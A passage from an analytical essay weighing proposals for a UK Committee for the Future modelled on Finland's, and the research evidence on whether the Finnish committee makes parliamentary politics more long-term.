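Anderson had made a more modest proposal, that the House of Lords alone could set up a Committee for the Future, if necessary as an unofficial experiment. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development turned this into a formal proposal, which 33 peers endorsed and the APPG informally supported. A Lords committee would avoid one weakness of the Finnish model, because peers do not need to win votes from people alive today. But being unelected also gives them less authority to tell an elected government what to do.

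### The Liaison Committee's Committee for the Future

The proposal closest to the Finnish model came from the House of Commons Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the select committees. In May 2024, after a year-long inquiry into how well the government thinks about strategy, it recommended that the next Parliament have a new select committee on national strategic priorities, or Committee for the Future. In *Senior MPs urge civil service to 'break cycle of siloed, short-term thinking'* (2024), a report for the magazine *Civil Service World*, Tevye Markson called the proposed committee "Finland-inspired".

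The House of Commons Liaison Committee's *Urgent reform of Whitehall culture required to improve strategic decision making* (2024) proposes a new committee that would hold ministers and officials to account for the government's national strategy and pay particular attention to the interests of future generations. It would not have to follow the daily work of any one department, so it could look at problems that cross several of them. The Liaison Committee did not ask for the new committee to have a veto.

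This job is more demanding than the Finnish Committee's in one way, since the British committee would check whether ministers carried out their strategy. The Liaison Committee also wanted each new government to publish a national strategy with five or six priorities and to report on it to Parliament every year. That would give the British committee a government document to respond to, as the Report on the Future does in Finland. Without one, it would have to decide for itself what the government's long-term plans were before it could criticise them.

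MPs on the Liaison Committee were worried about weak strategy in Whitehall and about young people losing faith in democracy, and they mentioned housing, national debt and climate change. Existential risk was not their main argument. One of their two specialist advisers came from the School of International Futures, which promotes long-term policymaking. In the School's *Politicians, Future Generations and protecting Democracy*, the adviser names Finland, Singapore and Wales as leading examples, and describes the proposed committee partly as a way to connect strategic thinkers outside government. That role is closer to the Finnish Committee's think-tank work than to the scrutiny the MPs emphasised.

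The government rejected the idea in April 2025. In its response, published in the House of Commons Liaison Committee's *Promoting national strategy* (2025), it said it was "not convinced" such a committee was needed, because existing select committees already examined their departments' strategic priorities. Howe's warning gives this argument some force, since a specialist committee could encourage the others to neglect the future. But the chairs of those existing committees thought that something was missing.

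Sir Bernard Jenkin, who had led the inquiry, was disappointed. In a statement included in the House of Commons Liaison Committee's *Government Response welcomed by former and current Liaison Committee chairs* (2025), he said that other national parliaments had adopted the idea and that it "will not go away". His successor, Dame Meg Hillier, welcomed the response as a whole and hoped it would start a conversation about thinking beyond a five-year term.

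Finnish history gives Jenkin some reason for patience. Anderson quotes Groombridge's account of how successive governments "strenuously resisted" making the Finnish Committee permanent. Two MPs, one Green and one Conservative, led the effort that eventually succeeded. But Finland already had a temporary committee whose work MPs could point to. British campaigners were asking for a permanent committee without having tried a temporary one, so Anderson's suggestion of an unofficial experiment seems sensible.

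### The campaign that began in 2026

On 17 March 2026 politicians and civil society groups met at the House of Commons to revive the proposal. The School of International Futures organised the event with a coalition of more than twenty organisations. In *Why long-term national strategy is mission-critical for British democracy*, Davies-Tyrie, Singh and Zuzarte Tully (2026) argue for a committee that could scrutinise government strategy, work across party lines, provide continuity between elections and encourage a national conversation about the future. Like the Liaison Committee, they do not ask for the committee to have the power to block laws.

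They mention Finland first among the countries with institutions Britain could learn from, but say only that it brought its Committee into parliament in 1993. They then claim that long-term capability has been the foundation of "remarkable" economic and social transformations in some countries, without naming those countries or explaining how the institutions contributed. They use Finland only to show that a parliament can have such a committee.

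The campaign has gained support inside the civil service. The government's 2025 response noted the appointment of Lucy Smith, a senior civil servant, to a fellowship on long-term strategy. Her *National Strategy Playbook*, published late that year, endorsed the committee, which the government had just rejected.

Younger campaigners want more than the Finnish model offers. In *Giving Youth a Voice in Our Future* (2026), the UK Youth Climate Coalition welcomes the committee but wants young people to take part from the start, perhaps through youth boards or scrutiny panels. Some of those it surveyed also want a Future Generations Act and a commissioner, as in Wales. Sophie Daud, who trains young people for diplomacy, had been less keen on youth boards when she gave evidence alongside Howe. She said they were well meant, but that often young people question some officials and then nothing happens.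 She preferred to involve young people while a particular strategy was being written.

The young people surveyed mostly talked about climate change, housing and public services. Davies-Tyrie and colleagues write about similar problems, along with care, ageing and national security. These issues are long-term compared with an election cycle, but many of the people affected are already alive. Longtermists could support the same committee for the sake of people born centuries from now, but nothing in the current proposal requires its members to spend time on engineered pandemics or human extinction, so longtermists would still have to persuade them to do so.

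The campaigners said in March that Parliament could have its committee "within the year". By early December 2026 there was no sign that the Commons had created one.

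## Does the evidence show that the Committee makes politics more long-term?

Researchers had hardly studied the Committee when Jones and colleagues wrote in 2018 that it seemed to have had substantial impact. Two Finnish political scientists, Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio, have since done most of the research, largely through interviews. Koskimaa and another political scientist, Chris Hanretty, have also measured whether sitting on the Committee changes what MPs say.

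### What insiders say

*Encouraging a longer time horizon* (Koskimaa and Raunio, 2020) draws on parliamentary documents and 14 interviews from the spring of 2019, totalling about 17 hours. The interviewees were four current or former chairs of the Committee, two other current or former members, seven senior parliamentary officials and one official from the Prime Minister's Office. They knew the Committee well but were not neutral judges of its influence, because they had all either sat on it or worked for parliament or the ministry it deals with.

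The interviewees valued the way the Committee works, which resembles an academic seminar. It hears from more researchers and fewer interest groups than other committees do, and there is little division between government and opposition. Members usually spend more than six months hearing experts before they settle their programme for the term. The resolutions that parliament adopts on the Committee's proposal also stay in force after an election, until the Committee drops them, so a new government can face demands that parliament made of its predecessor.

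Getting other politicians to pay attention is harder. The Committee produced 76 publications between 2000 and 2018, more than a third well over 100 pages long. Interviewees said that few MPs had time for such detailed reports, which were also difficult to connect to the rest of parliament's business. Over the same period, the Committee gave other committees 82 opinions, only one of them on legislation. Its resolutions are often so general that several ministries share responsibility for them, which makes it hard to check whether they have been carried out.

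Many politicians did not want a permanent committee. In December 1999 the Constitutional Law Committee voted 13 to 4 against the idea, and the full chamber approved it by only 96 votes to 73. By 2019 nobody was trying to abolish the Committee, partly for reasons that have little to do with its usefulness. It threatened no party or other committee, it brought parliament praise from abroad, and no politician could say in public that the future was unimportant. It still ranked low among the committees, and some of its experiments had attracted ridicule. Koskimaa and Raunio write that one can also see it as a "harmless sideshow".

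They think its influence is mostly indirect, through members who take what they have learned to other committees, their parties or the government. Interviewees named reports on welfare reform, digital education and population whose ideas later appeared in government programmes. Four of the six prime ministers appointed since 2000 had been members. One of them, Jyrki Katainen, said that two terms on the Committee had significantly affected his later political priorities.

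The list of prime ministers doesn't show what they would have done without the Committee. Politicians who already care about the long term are more likely to ask for a seat. Katainen was also speaking at the Committee's 25th-anniversary celebration, where he was unlikely to criticise it. An idea may appear in a Committee report and then in a government programme because the same experts advised on both.

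### Three routes to influence

Koskimaa and Raunio (2024) later used the Finnish case in *Political Institutions and Long-Term Policymaking* to explain how such a committee could affect policy. They held 18 interviews between 2019 and 2021, again with people from the Committee, parliament and the Prime Minister's Office. They say they aim to identify possible routes of influence that other researchers could test, not to measure policy effects.

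One way the Committee can make politics more long-term is by bringing more people into foresight and keeping them involved. Charities, companies and researchers can work with it without taking a party's side, and MPs from all parties have an interest in preserving it. One interviewee contrasted this with Sweden, where the government runs foresight and new governments have usually stopped their predecessors' projects.

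A committee can also make the government explain its view of the future and answer questions about it. The Finnish Committee asked Juha Sipilä's government (2015–2019) to give ministries a larger part in preparing the Report on the Future, and Parliament made further demands in 2022. *Valiokunnan mietintö TuVM 1/2026 vp* (2026), the Committee's reply to the latest report, says that the ministries' joint work on the report's first part follows those demands. This is fairly good evidence that the Committee can change how the government studies the future.

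The last way the Committee might make politics more long-term is by involving the public. In 2013 it used an online platform to collect citizens' ideas for the law on off-road traffic, such as snowmobiles, and it later combined online participation with expert hearings for a report on the future of the welfare state. Koskimaa and Raunio argue that this makes long-term policymaking more legitimate. It may, but citizens can be as short-sighted as politicians, and the off-road traffic law does not obviously concern people born in 2150.

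A government can take part in all of this without changing its decisions. Koskimaa and Raunio call the Committee's direct effects on policy "selective at best" and hard to separate from those of the wider foresight network or the ordinary work of ministries. They are more confident that the Committee helped to build that network, and they doubt the network would have become so well established without MPs' support.

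### One more sentence in three hundred

*A More Future-Oriented Legislature* (Hanretty and Koskimaa 2025) measures how much MPs talk about the future in plenary debates. It looks at whether the sentences in each MP's speeches are about the past, the present or the future, and compares the same MPs before, during and after their time on the Committee.

Comparing the same MPs at different times is a better test of the Committee's effect than comparing members with other MPs. Someone who asks to join a committee for the future probably talks about the future already, so members could differ from other MPs even if the Committee had no effect. Following the same MPs over time removes differences between them that were there all along.

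Hanretty and Hussain's *Sentences From the House of Commons Annotated for Temporal Focus, 1979-2023* describes a related British dataset that shows how researchers can classify so many speeches. Two people separately labelled almost 4,000 randomly chosen sentences as past, present or future, then agreed on a final label for each. The researchers used these examples to train a language model to label other speeches. The British labelling rules are only a guide to the Finnish study because they rely partly on words such as "will" and "shall", and Finnish has no separate future tense.

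Hanretty and Koskimaa found that members of the Committee say roughly one more future-focused sentence in every three hundred than non-members. The effect is statistically significant, meaning chance alone would be unlikely to produce it, but they call it modest.

British figures help to show how modest. In The House's *The Professor Will See You Now*, the political scientist Philip Cowley reports that 13 per cent of sentences spoken in the Commons since the 1940s have been about the future. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Finnish MPs start from the same level:

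- Without the Committee's effect, an MP who speaks 300 sentences says 0.13 × 300 = 39 about the future.
- With it, the MP says 40, which is 13.3 per cent of the total.

The share of sentences focused on the future rises by a third of a percentage point, which means about 2.6 per cent more such sentences. If Finnish MPs actually start from 20 per cent, the change is from 60 sentences in 300 to 61, an increase of about 1.7 per cent.

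Age makes a bigger difference. *Legislators talk less about the future as they age* (Hanretty and colleagues, 2025) finds that in the British, Irish and Canadian lower houses and the Australian Senate, politicians' focus on the future declines slowly from age 50 to 65 and faster after that. Cowley puts the largest gap between the oldest and youngest politicians at about five percentage points, or 15 sentences in 300, and thinks even that may not matter hugely in practice.

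Part of the Finnish effect might arise simply because members have an obvious reason to speak when the plenary debates the Report on the Future, which is the Committee's own business. But a comparison with non-members could also miss some of the Committee's influence. If those debates lead members and non-members alike to talk more about the future, the difference between them will not grow.

Speeches about the long term also don't necessarily change policy, since an MP can talk about 2050 and then vote for a budget that makes no provision for it. Party discipline is strong in the Finnish parliament, so even an MP whose views have changed may vote as before.

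Under the British rules, a sentence can count as being about the future if it concerns anything later than the same day, so it need not concern distant generations. The coders counted an MP's remark that trains between Chester and Shrewsbury would become hourly later that year. They did not count Geoffrey Howe's argument in 1989 that the Soviet Union should cut its weapons to NATO levels, because a recommendation alone was not enough. The measure shows whether politicians look ahead at all, but not whether they are thinking about existential risk.

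### The gap between foresight and decisions

Tynkkynen acknowledged in 2014 that even the Committee could have trouble looking far ahead. He said that four years could seem long to some politicians, and 20 or 50 unimaginable. He still valued the Committee as a place to try things out. It had run a short-story competition about "black swans", rare and unexpected events with drastic effects, and published the best entries in three languages. Longtermists might well approve of this, but Tynkkynen did not say that the stories had changed how Finland prepares for such events.

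Ten years later, Finnish practitioners were still worried about impact. Vera Djakonoff and Atte Ojanen of the think tank Demos Helsinki wrote the Long-term governance hub's *Towards Long-Term Governance* after an October 2024 workshop with participants from ministries, agencies, research institutions and charities. They describe an "impact gap" between Finland's knowledge of possible futures and its decisions. Crises and elections take up politicians' time, leaders do not always understand or value foresight, and the work is scattered across separate bodies. Much of it covers no more than the next decade. Their criticism applies to the whole Finnish system, so the Committee is not solely responsible, but it has been part of that system for three decades.

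Several ministries described the same problem to the Finnish Parliament's Committee for the Future in 2026. They said that the government does not systematically connect foresight to budgets or savings decisions, and that financial planning still relies largely on information about the past. Djakonoff and Ojanen were among the experts the Committee heard, so the Committee's reply is not entirely independent of their white paper. The ministries' evidence is still persuasive because they were admitting a weakness in their own work.

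Other committees showed limited interest too. Parliament asked sixteen for opinions on the report, but only seven gave one, and the Finance Committee was not among them. This weakens the idea that asking every committee for its views stops them from leaving long-term issues to a specialist body.

The gaps in the government's report also matter to longtermists. The Committee pointed out that the report treats epidemics, volcanic eruptions and solar storms as "wild cards", somewhat separate from the main analysis, and that it does not estimate how likely its scenarios are. A government that wanted to prepare for the worst catastrophes would need to integrate such events more fully into its analysis and estimate the likelihood of its scenarios. The Committee deserves some credit for noticing these gaps, though its reply also leaves open when a "future generation" begins.

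### Committees in other countries

Since 2010 several parliaments have set up committees inspired by Finland's, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Proactive parliaments* (2025). The most careful comparison is Koskimaa and Raunio's *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures* (2023). They sent a survey to every national parliament, checked the parliaments' websites and interviewed ten MPs and officials. They found eight committees (in Finland, Chile, Brazil, Austria, Iceland, the Philippines, Lithuania and Uruguay) and two research centres attached to the parliaments of Estonia and South Korea.

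Most of these bodies choose their own subjects, work with outside experts and publish broad reports. Koskimaa and Raunio see the same trade-off between influence and survival as Jones and colleagues did. Finland fits this pattern, but the other bodies are not fully independent evidence for it, because many copied the Finnish model. They are also young, and the oldest of them, in Chile, dates from 2012.

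Argentina's Future Commission was another weak body that did not last. The Senate created it in 2019 as a purely consultative body, and it began a study of the future of work. It ended within months, when the government changed, and never published its report. Koskimaa and Raunio think it had too little support among senators and no firm place in the exchanges between government and parliament. Finland had both, as well as an active network of futures researchers, which a country cannot get by copying a committee's rules.

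In *Parliamentary Committees for the Future*, an article for the United Nations University, Aceituno (2025) counts at least 14 committees or equivalent bodies and calls the model durable and proven. But her table lists 13 as active and four as failed or disbanded. Those four are in Israel, Mexico, Argentina and Germany. The German entry may be a mix-up with Austria, whose upper house has the same name as Germany's and set up a committee with almost the same title in the same year. The table omits Hungary's abolished commissioner.

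Most of the rise from ten to 14 comes from a looser definition. Aceituno includes Scotland's Futures Forum and the British APPG for Future Generations, which Koskimaa and Raunio left out. Without those two, her active list is the same ten countries plus Paraguay. This matters for the Westminster proposal, which Davies-Tyrie and colleagues describe as gaining momentum, because a growing number of committees shows that the idea is popular among parliaments, not that it works.

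Chile may offer better evidence of results. Koskimaa and Raunio say its Senate committee was behind the creation of a science ministry in 2018, and Aceituno says that several subjects such committees study, including the protection of brain data, have entered Chilean law through the committee. If so, a future committee can affect legislation without being abolished for it. Both accounts are brief, though, and neither explains how much the committee contributed.

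### Can slow influence answer the doubts?

Defenders of the Finnish Committee would say that this is the wrong kind of evidence to look for, because a committee can change how politicians think without leaving its name on many laws, and an idea may take years to reach a government programme. Koskimaa and Raunio suggest that its best contribution may be "big ideas" that specialised ministries would miss. Raunio has also recommended that other parliaments set up committees for the future. At a seminar reported by the Austrian Parliament, he said that Finland's committee had significantly improved the status of foresight in decision-making.

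The Committee's record on technology is some evidence that it makes politics more long-term. In 2018, its assessment of a hundred technologies ranked neural networks and deep learning first, several years before generative AI reached the public. A government that took this ranking seriously would have had extra time to prepare. But early warning is only useful if someone acts on it, and in 2026 the Committee was still asking the government to prepare better for the challenges of AI.

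The argument about slow influence explains how the Committee could have affected policy without researchers measuring an effect. It is less convincing as a defence of strong claims about impact, because supporters could make the same argument about any committee that publishes reports. Changed habits should also show up fairly quickly in what members say, and the measured effect there is small.

Researchers could test the slower effects too. They could use the government's yearly reports on parliament's resolutions to follow individual demands over several terms and see which ones changed a law or a budget. They could also check whether former members who become ministers make different long-term decisions from colleagues who never sat on the Committee.
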